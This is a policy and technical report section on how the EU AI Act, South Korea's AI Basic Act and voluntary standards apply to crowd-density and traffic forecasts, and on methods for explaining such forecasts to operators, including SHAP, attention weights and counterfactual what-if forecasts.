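The exemption in the second case comes from Article 6(3) of the Act, which covers systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission interprets it strictly. Giving an operator general background information can count as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation about the case at hand can't. A supplier also can't qualify by splitting a product into modules, because if a forecast and a recommendation work together, the Commission assesses them as a single system.

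The same reasoning applies to crowds. "The quay will reach 4.4 people per square metre at 20:10" is a forecast without a dispatch decision, whereas "Send two ambulances to the quay" is a recommendation about emergency services. "Send ten more stewards" probably does not count as one, because an organiser's own stewards are not usually an emergency service, though this depends on national law.

A crowd system that uses cameras can also fall under a third entry, emotion recognition. In the draft's example, cameras on the walls or ceiling of a concert venue analyse voices, faces and movements, and the organisers send more security staff to any area where the mood turns aggressive. The European Commission classifies this system as high-risk because it assesses the audience's mood by reading individual people's emotions. The Commission also doubts the science behind emotion recognition, since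 people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Counting people or merely detecting a gesture or movement is not emotion recognition. A product that offers an "agitation score" alongside its density figures may therefore be high-risk because of the score alone.

Article 50 of the Act separately requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, which at a festival means the audience.

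### Where a crowd-density forecast falls

A plain crowd-density forecast for a festival site falls outside all three entries because it concerns pedestrians and isn't used to dispatch anyone or recognise emotions. It still fits the Act's general definition of a safety component well. The European Parliament and Council rewrote that definition in July 2026, after the Commission had published its draft. A component now has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, and preventing crushes is the main reason to forecast crowd density. The high-risk rules don't apply to the festival forecast because Annex III doesn't cover the place where people use it.

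Forecasts of crowding on a busy street are harder to classify. If a designated road authority forecasts the density of a crowd spilling from the pavement onto the carriageway, and a traffic controller uses the forecast to decide whether to close the road, this is at least arguably the management of road traffic. The draft would probably still exclude the forecast, because it requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a crush can kill people without damaging the road.

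The Act gives grounds for a wider reading. Recital 55, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act, describes these components as protecting the infrastructure *or* people's health and safety. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A new paragraph 1b in Article 6, added by the European Parliament and Council, repeats this for products sold as aids to efficiency or convenience. In the part of its draft about regulated products, the European Commission itself counts false negatives and late outputs as failures. A forecast of 4.4 when the true figure will be 5.5 is a false negative that could keep the road open.

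There are still good reasons to leave advisory tools outside the high-risk category. A person makes the decision and can look at the cameras, phone a steward or ignore the figure. Documentation and testing cost money, and small suppliers might withdraw products that make events safer. If a city then went back to counting by eye, the rule would make people less safe. Lawmakers were also concerned, according to the Digital Omnibus, that the old definition risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a commentary from an association for intelligent transport, welcomes the clearer separation between route optimisation and safety-critical control.

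The main argument against leaving them out is that the operator's check may be weak in practice. At 20:00 the crowd manager has 8.3 minutes and spends about four of them checking the count and agreeing the closure with the police. A camera shows only how many people are on the quay now, so it can't confirm a forecast for 20:10. If the figure is too low, the crowd manager may never begin the check. Article 14 addresses the danger of over-reliance on advice, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The draft is also inconsistent about human involvement. It states that such involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk, and it treats staffing recommendations as decisive in the wildfire example, but it excludes the traffic platform partly because the platform doesn't trigger changes directly.

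The case for applying the rules to a forecast is strongest when the operator has no independent way to check it in the time available. A dashboard for planning next month's roadworks can safely stay outside the rules, but an unexplained ten-minute forecast that determines whether a road stays open has much more in common with the wildfire tool.

### Draft guidance and postponed dates

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 to help suppliers, deployers and the authorities that enforce the Act. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

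Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission. A supplier that disagrees with an example in the guidelines should therefore write down its reasons before selling the system.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, emergency dispatch and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, if a high-risk system is intended for public authorities, such as an emergency dispatch system that a city buys in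 2026, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

### Aviation and rail

Aircraft, air traffic systems and trains have their own safety laws, and the AI Act mostly applies through them. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in these products, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the aviation and rail laws. The 2026 amendment added this instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation.

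In its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA, the aviation safety agency, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The agency's earlier concept paper, which gives the definition of explainability that includes appropriate timing, is the best guide to what it wants from an explanation.

Under the concept paper, the applicant, usually the supplier, should decide for each output whether the user needs an explanation. The explanation should indicate how reliable the output is and let the user judge whether it is appropriate. The level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and users should be able to ask for more. The applicant must also define when the explanation appears, taking into account how urgent the situation is. Article 13 is less specific about timing. A control room outside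 aviation could copy these requirements into a tender almost unchanged, specifying in seconds when the explanation must appear.

EASA opened the notice for comment in November 2025, and its page still presents it as a proposal. The notice changes no one's duties until the agency adopts it. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight air traffic controllers, who wanted little explanation during live work and more detail afterwards. That preference is compatible with the concept paper, which leaves the supplier to justify the timing of explanations.

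The rules for railways are similar. The European Commission's example of a rail safety component is an AI system on a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. The German dispatching assistant that recommends changes to the order of trains would probably not count as a safety component, because it doesn't drive trains and separate signalling equipment protects them from each other. A bad recommendation could still delay many passengers.

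Neither rail product law nor the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III covers forecasts of crowding on station platforms. Rail product law deals with trains, tracks and signalling, and the Annex III entry covers road traffic but not rail. A station supervisor who decides whether trains should skip the station may therefore have no right under either law to an interpretable forecast, even though the danger to passengers is as great as on a road.

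### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, takes a more direct approach to explanations. It regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. These fields include the main operation of transport vehicles, facilities and systems. Unlike the EU's Annex III entry, the list does not single out roads.

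Businesses that supply high-impact AI, or services built on it, must prepare a way to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They must also provide for human supervision, manage risks and keep records of what they did. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

A forecast that helps Seoul Metro decide whether trains should skip a station could well be high-impact. The camera alarm for Itaewon's streets is a less obvious case, because a street crowd is not clearly part of a transport system. Where the law applies, the main criteria behind a result would show the operator why the system produced it. An outline of the training data would be useful to an auditor, but it would rarely help someone decide whether to close a gate. The law sets no deadline for an explanation.

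### What the voluntary standards ask for

Standards can give these general duties more detail. In the EU, a supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Suppliers have no harmonised standard yet for Article 13 or 14.

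International standards are available now, but following them doesn't bring this legal benefit. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and to identify and provide the information users need. An auditor can certify that the organisation's management of AI meets the standard, but the certificate doesn't show that a crowd manager can understand a particular screen. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, describes the aims that different groups may have for explanations and the methods that can serve them. It is more useful for choosing a method than for checking the result.

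IEEE 7001 (2021), from the engineering association IEEE, is the easiest to turn into a test. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the levels rise roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief answer to "Why did you do that?" |
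| 4 | A brief answer to "What would you do if this happened?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation |

A buyer can specify a level and check it in a demonstration. However, the standard covers the behaviour of autonomous systems, and level 4 concerns what the system would do. A crowd manager needs to know how the crowd will behave if the gate stays open for three more minutes, and a system could reach level 4 without answering that. A higher level isn't always better, because a continuous explanation could distract the crowd manager when time is short.

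The US standards agency NIST offers guidance in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should explain, validate and document the model and interpret its output in context. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is more precise. A system should give reasons for its outputs, and those reasons should be clear to its users and correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its output. Under this last principle, the quay's screen would have to flag or withhold a forecast made with a stopped counter. NIST sets no pass mark for any of the four principles, so the buyer has to add one.

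### Classifying the quay system

The festival's system counts people at the gate, forecasts density and shows the latest time to order a closure. It is not part of a regulated product, and it does not manage road traffic, dispatch emergency services or detect emotions. Under the Commission's draft it is therefore not high-risk, and none of the five articles in the first table applies to it. The organiser still has one general duty under Article 4 of the Act, as amended, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

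Small changes to the system can alter this result.

| Version of the system | Likely class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the forecast and the latest time to close the gate | Not high-risk | No entry in Annex III covers it |
| Also recommends where to send ambulances | High-risk | It guides the dispatch of emergency services |
| Also rates the crowd's aggression from faces and voices | High-risk | It recognises emotions |
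| Sets the traffic lights on the approach road | High-risk if the user is a designated road authority | It controls road traffic |
| Warns when the crowd is too heavy for a weak quay wall | Possibly high-risk if the user is a designated road authority | It resembles the draft's heavy-object example |
| Closes a powered gate by itself | Depends on the gate and on machinery law | It may be a safety component of a machine |

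The weight version is more plausible than it looks. At 5.0 people per square metre and 75 kilograms each, the crowd puts 375 kilograms on every square metre of the quay. An old wall might need a lower density limit than crowd safety does, in which case a model built to protect people from each other would also be protecting the structure.

The organiser can still use the contract to require the useful parts of Articles 13 and 14, including the forecast's usual error, a list of what the model leaves out, a warning when a counter stops working and a clear right to overrule the forecast. The supplier has to know most of this to build a sound product, so the extra cost should be small compared with that of full high-risk compliance.

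The contract should also specify what the system is not for. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that puts a system to a new, high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the control room began using the quay forecast to dispatch ambulances, the organiser could become responsible for the technical documentation of a model it didn't build. The original supplier must normally help with that, but under the amendment by the European Parliament and Council, it need not hand over the documentation if it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

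## Explaining why the model predicts what it does

A contract can require the supplier to explain each forecast, but the supplier still has to decide how. It can build a model simple enough for people to follow, so that the calculation is the explanation, or it can build whatever model forecasts best and explain the output afterwards with a separate method.

### Readable models and opaque models

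A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. On the quay, the model could be the number of people present plus arrivals minus departures. A crowd manager who hears that a ferry is late can take its passengers out of the sum and recalculate. When a supplier adds an explanation afterwards, someone also has to check its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. Readable models aren't always less accurate, as the electricity-grid forecasts showed.

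The strongest argument for an opaque model is that it may be right when a readable one is wrong. If the density at 20:10 will be 5.3, an unexplained forecast of 5.3 from a model with a good record is far more useful than a well-explained forecast of 4.4.

In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) gave up some accuracy so that they could explain their predictions of which stretches of the Dutch railway would often have late trains in a given month. An earlier study of Dutch delays had forecast future months much better with deep learning models that combine the network's structure with its history. Bao and colleagues instead used groups of decision trees, because they could calculate how much the trees relied on each input. Their models were less accurate on months after the training period, and the explanations linked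 part of this loss to unstable weather inputs. This approach suits a researcher who wants to know why forecasts deteriorate, but a dispatcher might well prefer the more accurate forecast.

A buyer can choose between the two models by asking for both and comparing their errors in the most crowded hours, since average accuracy is a poor guide to those hours. If the difference is small, the readable model is the better purchase. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the readable model's simple sum can stay on the screen as a cross-check, and a large gap between the two figures is a good reason to look at the cameras.

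### Additive models at British railway stations

London North Eastern Railway (LNER) forecasts how many passengers will need help to board, leave or change trains, so that it can roster enough staff. Sheehan and Timoshenko (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning*, describe its system, which has been in live use since December 2025 and covers 13 stations. It uses Prophet, a forecasting tool whose output is a sum:

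*y*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) + *x*(*t*)·*β* + *ε*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the number of booked assistance events at a station in hour *t*. The trend *g* consists of straight lines joined end to end. The seasonal part *s* adds up daily, weekly and yearly patterns, and *h* covers holidays. The term *x*(*t*)·*β* contains the other drivers, mainly the bookings made so far and, for forecasts up to a week ahead, the weather. Each driver is multiplied by a weight that the model has learned. The remaining error is *ε*.

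Sheehan and Timoshenko plot each part of the prediction for York as a separate line, so a planner can see whether a busy day comes from the season, the calendar or a rush of bookings. This affects how far to rely on the prediction, because bookings are requests that passengers have already made, while a holiday effect is an estimate from earlier years.

The holiday part was particularly useful at Christmas 2025. Demand normally jumps on 27 December, the first day of trains after Christmas, but that day fell on a Saturday and the peak spread over three days. LNER's old method, which added growth to the previous year's figures, would have underestimated 29 December by more than 700 bookings across the 13 stations. The new model treats Christmas as a period of several days rather than a fixed date, and its error was about 93% smaller.

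LNER uses five versions of the model for different forecast horizons, because about 44% of bookings arrive in the last week. At York, the old method was wrong by an average of 24.2 events a day. The new model's average error is 19.6 for forecasts made more than four weeks ahead and 6.9 for those made one or two days ahead. When a date moves from eight days ahead to seven, a different version takes over, and the forecast can change even though nothing has happened at the station. A screen that explains changes in the forecast should show when a switch of version caused them.

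Assistance failures due to a lack of staff fell by about half after the launch, compared with the equivalent period before. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only a few months, and other changes at the stations could have contributed to the fall.

The chart shows only the parts of the sum, so it doesn't reveal what is missing. The York model's largest errors coincided with engineering works, for which it had no input, and the chart would have looked as complete on those days as on any other.

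Simple additive models also assume that the effect of each part doesn't depend on the others. LNER's team tested versions in which the seasonal pattern grows with the trend, but interactions can be stronger on a quay. For example, a slow exit matters much more when a ferry has just docked.

### SHAP, step by step

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces a similar sum for a model that doesn't work by adding parts. It is an attribution method, which means it breaks down one forecast into the amounts that each input contributed. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's winnings according to what each player adds. *Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management* (Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues, 2021) uses SHAP to explain forecasts of aviation risk from XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting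 the errors of the earlier ones.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Start from the baseline, which is the model's average forecast when it has none of the inputs for this case.
2. Supply the actual value of one input and record how much the forecast changes.
3. Supply the remaining inputs one at a time, recording each change.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs, because the effect of one can depend on which others the model already has.
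5. Average each input's changes over all the orders.

As a formula, the attribution of input *j* is

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. There are *p* inputs in total, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The second is the change in the forecast when *j* is added to *S*.

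For the quay at 20:10, SHAP gives:

| | Contribution (people per square metre) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual for this hour (baseline) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Current density | +0.8 | 3.2 |
| Ferry arrivals | +0.9 | 4.1 |
| Slow exit | +0.5 | 4.6 |
| Rain | −0.2 | 4.4 |

To see where the 0.9 comes from, suppose that current density always adds 0.8 and rain always subtracts 0.2. Ferry arrivals alone would add 0.7 and the slow exit alone 0.3, but together they add 1.4 because the new arrivals queue behind the people trying to leave. The four inputs have 24 possible orders, and ferry arrivals come before the slow exit in half of them.

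| Order | Ferry arrivals add | Slow exit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry before exit (12 orders) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exit before ferry (12 orders) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 |

SHAP therefore divides the extra 0.4 equally between the two. The contributions and the baseline always add up to the forecast. The number of sets grows from 16 with four inputs to more than a million with 20, so programs use a shortcut for decision trees and usually work from a sample of the sets for other models.

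LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Xie and colleagues also used, makes small random changes to the inputs, records the resulting forecasts and fits a simple model to them. It balances how closely the simple model matches the original model near the case being explained against how complex the simple model is. The contributions LIME assigns to the inputs need not add up to the forecast. Even if the numbers from SHAP, LIME or a similar toolkit called DALEX are right, controllers may not be able to understand them.

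The SHAP table compares the forecast with a baseline (the foil), so it explains why the forecast is 4.4 rather than the usual 2.4. At 20:00 the crowd manager may instead want to know why the forecast is 4.4 when the quay now has 3.0. The simple sum answers that question better, because it shows that arrivals add 2.0 and departures subtract 0.6. To show what changed between forecasts, a program can subtract the previous SHAP table from the current one. If ferry arrivals contributed 0.4 to the previous forecast of 3.9 and no other contribution has changed, the ferry accounts for the whole rise of 0.5.

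Operators can also misread the units of an explanation. *AMBIT* (2025) breaks down forecasts of hourly trips between pairs of places into a baseline and SHAP contributions on a logarithmic scale. On a natural-log scale, a contribution of +0.7 doubles the forecast, but an operator could take it to mean 0.7 of a trip. The supplier should therefore convert such figures before they reach a control room.

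### A crowd forecast that experts corrected with SHAP

The most relevant test of SHAP on crowds comes from Scheveningen, a Dutch seaside resort. *CrowdSense* (Wachsenegger, Graser and colleagues, 2025) forecast hourly visitor numbers there 11 days ahead. The data ran from May 2022 to October 2024 and covered the weather, holidays, events, crowd estimates from a voluntary phone app, and three car parks. The car parks fill one after another, so cars in the last one are a strong sign of an exceptionally busy day. Such days are rare, and high-risk hours made up 1.47% of the training data and 3.46% of the test data.

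The researchers trained an XGBoost model and built a dashboard that showed its forecast, its inputs and the SHAP contributions on one timeline. Experts used the dashboard to look for mistakes. They corrected faulty parking data, changed the weight given to holidays and weekends, and adjusted how the model treated the time of day. The researchers then retrained the model and repeated the process. The table gives R², the share of the variation in visitor numbers that each forecast accounts for.

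| Forecast | R² |
|---|---|
| Last week's figures repeated | 0.38 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (deep learning) | 0.60 |
| Temporal Convolutional Network (deep learning) | 0.69 |
| XGBoost, uncorrected | 0.70 |
| TimeGPT, a general model with no training on this data | 0.76 |
| XGBoost after one round of corrections | 0.81 |
| After two rounds | 0.84 |
| After three rounds | 0.85 |
| After four rounds | 0.84 |

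Identifying high-risk hours was much harder. The model recognised 51 of 153 before the corrections and 65 afterwards, which the paper describes as a 27% improvement. It still rated the other 88 as medium, though none as low. The number of hours it wrongly rated as high-risk rose from 16 to 22.

These results support having experts inspect and correct a model. They support SHAP much less strongly, because the researchers had no comparison group that made corrections without seeing the contributions. Someone looking at a plain graph of the parking data might have found the same faults. The researchers also tuned XGBoost but left the other models at their default settings, so the comparison between models was uneven. They chose the third round as the best using the same test results they report, which probably slightly overstates its performance.

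The dashboard's users were experts with time to investigate, and Wachsenegger and colleagues acknowledge that using it takes some technical skill. Their study supports using SHAP to improve the model in the weeks before a festival, but it doesn't show that SHAP would help a crowd manager who has eight minutes to close a gate.

### Attention weights on a road network

Traffic on one stretch of road depends on what is coming towards it, so many road models pass information between sensors. They treat the network as a graph in which links join neighbouring sensors. A graph attention model handles each sensor roughly like this:

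1. It turns the recent readings of the sensor and of each neighbour into lists of numbers.
2. It scores each neighbour and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the neighbours' numbers using these weights.
4. It mixes the average with the sensor's own numbers and computes the forecast from the mixture.

Suppose sensor A, upstream on the main road, has a weight of 0.7 and sensor B, on a slip road, has a weight of 0.3. If 40% of the mixture comes from these neighbouring sensors, A supplies 28% of the total and B 12%. A map could show this as a thick line from A and a thin one from B. A traffic controller could see from the lines where the information came from, but not whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

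Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, studied the share that comes from the neighbours, the 40% in this example. Their starting model used one fixed mixing setting for all sensors and times. They replaced it with a gate, a number *ρ* between 0 and 1 that the model calculates afresh for each sensor at each time step:

new state = (1 − *ρ*) × own state + *ρ* × neighbours' average

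The model was trained on a year of data from 498 sensors on England's trunk roads to forecast half an hour ahead from the previous six hours. It relied more on neighbouring sensors when forecasting for busier ones, which makes physical sense because conditions spread more readily along a busy road. The gate, which controls how much the model uses neighbouring sensors, had a rank correlation with traffic flow of between 0.46 and 0.86 at the eight times tested, while its correlation with distance from London stayed between -0.19 and 0.19. Part of the correlation with flow may be automatic, however, since the model calculates the gate partly from the sensor's own recent traffic.

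The gate gives one total for all the neighbours, so a controller would still need the attention weights to find out which upstream sensor matters. This model has 32 of those weights per neighbour instead of one.

The researchers then retrained the model without one or both of its two attention layers to test whether it needed the parts it appeared to rely on. The average error was 124.3 vehicles an hour with both layers, about 118 with either one removed, and 127.8 with neither. Each layer could evidently replace the other, so a high gate value in one didn't show that the model needed it. In another version, a penalty during training pushed both gates almost to zero. That version's average error was 9.5 vehicles an hour lower than that of the model retrained without either layer, although the gate values suggested that the two errors should be nearly the same.

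The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once, they regard differences below about 4 vehicles an hour as meaningless, and using a different type of gate reversed their finding that either layer could be removed. Their main conclusion is still sound. A measurement taken inside a trained model gives only a hypothesis about which parts the model needs, which can be tested by removing the part and retraining the model.

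Researchers on language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that they could often change a model's weights drastically without changing its prediction, which makes it hard to see how one set of weights could be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its weights together with everything else, so substituting artificial ones afterwards proves little about the real ones. Defenders of attention weights also accept that a plausible account can be an explanation, while critics want the actual reason for a prediction.

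A controller who is about to divert traffic because of what sensor A shows needs an explanation that is accurate as well as plausible. The supplier can test the explanation by replacing A's readings with typical ones for that hour. If the forecast barely changes, the thick line on the map is misleading.

### How attributions mislead

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead an operator, often because two inputs measure the same thing. Suppose the supplier adds phone-location data to the quay model. Phones and cameras both measure the crowd already there, so SHAP may split the 0.8 for current density into 0.4 for each. Each input would then rank below the slow exit, and the crowd manager could conclude that the crowd matters less than before.

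Related inputs can also distort the calculation. To estimate a forecast without a certain input, SHAP programs often replace it with values from other days, which can produce combinations that never occur. At Scheveningen the last car park fills only after the others, but a program might run the model with the last one full and the first one empty, a case the training data doesn't cover. Wachsenegger and colleagues similarly warn that altering single readings in a time series can break up the sequence and produce misleading results.

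Grouping related inputs solves the ranking problem. *Scalable Transit Delay Prediction at City Scale* (2026) adds up the SHAP scores within each group, such as route identifiers or measures of time, and checks whether the rankings stay stable across different splits of the data. The quay's screen should likewise have a single line for "people here now", however many sensors contribute to it.

Another problem is that recent readings often dominate the attribution without telling the operator anything new. *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) explains forecasts of monthly air passenger numbers, in which the figure from 12 months earlier matters most, followed by the previous month's. At Scheveningen, too, recent visitor numbers were among the strongest influences. An explanation that the quay will be full because it is already filling up only repeats what the crowd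 manager can see on camera. It is more useful to explain only the expected change from the present density.

Some inputs are informative, but nobody can act on them. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) call the output of standard explanation methods "technically valid but operationally inert" in their survey of manufacturing, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*. In one system they discuss, the main signs of fatigue in factory workers were chest movement and maximum heart rate. This doesn't help a supervisor, who needs an instruction such as to lower a bench so that workers reach overhead less.

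The fuller explanation should include the rain, even though nobody on the quay can change it, because a crowd manager who sees the sky clearing will know that the forecast may now be slightly too low.

Even when staff can influence a factor, its contribution to the forecast doesn't predict what they will achieve by changing it. The slow exit contributes 0.5, but with the ferry already in, a normal exit would lower the model's forecast by 0.7, from 4.4 to 3.7. Bao and colleagues point out that SHAP measures how a model relies on correlations and doesn't identify causes, so the real effect could differ from both figures, and forecasting it takes a different method.

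### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn SHAP figures into a sentence such as "A ferry has docked and the exit is slow", which is easier to understand than a table of contributions. Transport operators have little experience with this so far. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 reports on language models in transport operations, of which one described a limited live pilot and none documented sustained routine use.

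The best measurements come from other fields. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP contributions to decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each model wrote explanations for 400 people. The researchers checked whether the text gave the right values, direction of each influence and order of importance.

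| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Most of the wrong directions were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound sensible but contradict the SHAP figures. In one dataset, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience usually sounds better.

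The same thing could easily happen on the quay. Rain lowers the forecast by 0.2, but a language model might write that rain is driving people under the shelters and making the crowd worse. A crowd manager would have no reason to doubt it. The strongest current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but an organiser may want to use a small one that is cheap and runs on a local computer.

Automatic checking catches many of these errors. In He and Martens (2026)|

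## Explaining what will happen if the operator acts

An attribution shows the crowd manager that a ferry and a slow exit have pushed the forecast to 4.4, but not what to do about it. The crowd manager can't send the ferry back and controls only the gate, which isn't one of the model's inputs. To decide whether to close the gate, they need a forecast of what closing it would do.

### Counterfactual explanations and what-if forecasts

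A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another output. On the quay, for example, the model would have forecast 4.0 for 20:10 if 160 people a minute had been arriving instead of 200. A program can find a counterfactual by altering the inputs and running the model again, so the result describes only the model's behaviour. A what-if forecast predicts what the crowd will do if the operator takes, delays or omits a stated action, such as ordering the gate closed at 20:00. This prediction can be wrong even if the model and its counterfactuals are working as designed.

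*Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2024) applies the method to traffic speeds and lets users restrict the search, for example by fixing the direction an input may change in. This makes the explanations more relevant to a particular scenario, but they still describe patterns the model has learned.

Treating a counterfactual as an instruction can lead someone to change more than necessary or to miss the expected result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that lends if a person's salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short, and the counterfactual explanation is that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to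 their savings. Side effects can also work against the goal. Moving a rice paddy uphill to improve the yield also makes it colder, which may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is sure to produce the predicted output only if the changed inputs don't affect any others.

Closing the gate to the quay creates a queue outside, and if that queue blocks the way out, fewer people can leave. Suppose departures fall from 60 a minute to 30 once the last arrivals are on the quay. If the closure is ordered at 20:00, the density at 20:10 would then be 3.72 people per square metre, instead of the 3.6 that the simple sum gives.

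### Closing the gate at 20:00 or at 20:04

The simple sum is enough to compare the crowd manager's options. The gate shuts four minutes after the order, and arrivals stop two minutes later.

| | Gate stays open | Order at 20:00 | Order at 20:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at 20:10 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Highest density by 20:15 | 5.1 and rising | 3.84, at 20:06 | 4.4, at 20:10 |
| Density at 20:15 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
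| People held outside at 20:10 | 0 | 1,200 | 400 |
| People held outside at 20:15 | 0 | 2,200 | 1,400 |

If the screen showed only the forecast for 20:10, an order at 20:04 would look pointless, because the density at 20:10 is 4.4 with or without it and the benefit appears later. A what-if forecast must therefore extend beyond the time the action takes to work, which on the quay means well beyond six minutes.

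The last two rows matter as much as the others. Suppose the approach to the gate has 400 square metres of standing room. If the order goes out at 20:00 and the gate shuts at 20:04, 2,000 people are waiting there by 20:14, and the density reaches 5.0 people per square metre. Without the closure, the quay would have passed 5.0 only seconds later. The crowd manager would have moved the danger from one side of the gate to the other, but on a screen that showed only the quay, the closure would look like a complete success. If stewards at the previous junction can turn away half of the new arrivals, the approach holds 1,000 people at 20:14, or 2.5 per square metre, but somebody then has to check where the other 1,000 went.

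A tender could require this:

"For every action it displays, the screen shall show the forecast density, up to 15 minutes after the order, of the quay and each space where people turned away are likely to wait or walk."

Forecasting where people go next is harder than counting those who can't get in. *Human-Flow Digital Twin for Predicting the Effects of Mobility Introduction* (Shima, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026) simulated visitors who choose their next destination by its distance and attractiveness, and represented a new transport service as a change in either. The simulated distribution of visitors across the area matched the real one with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 would mean identical proportions everywhere. That is accurate enough to identify the places likely to fill up, but not to predict whether a particular alley will stay below 5.0.

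### What past closures hide

Most forecasting models learn from records of what happened, including everything staff did to prevent trouble. Suppose the quay looked exactly as it does now on ten earlier evenings, and staff closed the gate immediately on eight of them. Fifteen minutes later the density was 3.3 on those eight evenings and 5.1 on the other two. A model trained on all ten would forecast the average, about 3.7. A crowd manager who took this to mean the quay was safe would leave the gate open, and the density would reach 5.1.

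The model would do well in an ordinary accuracy test, because its forecast is right on average as long as staff keep closing the gate eight times in ten. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the medical equivalent of this forecast a risk "under current care". Its best-known example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home because of the rating could have harmed them.

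Two obvious repairs don't work either. The first is adding the gate's position as an input. Staff close gates on the worst evenings, sometimes for reasons that no sensor records, such as a radio message about a second ferry, so the model may learn that closed gates go with bigger crowds. Similarly, a heart-disease model that van Geloven and colleagues examined estimates one woman's five-year risk at 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't, probably because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at high risk. Stopping the tablets would not help her. The second repair is training only on evenings when the gate stayed open. Staff may have left it open because they could see that the crowd was thinning, in which case the model will underestimate the crowd on evenings when it isn't thinning.

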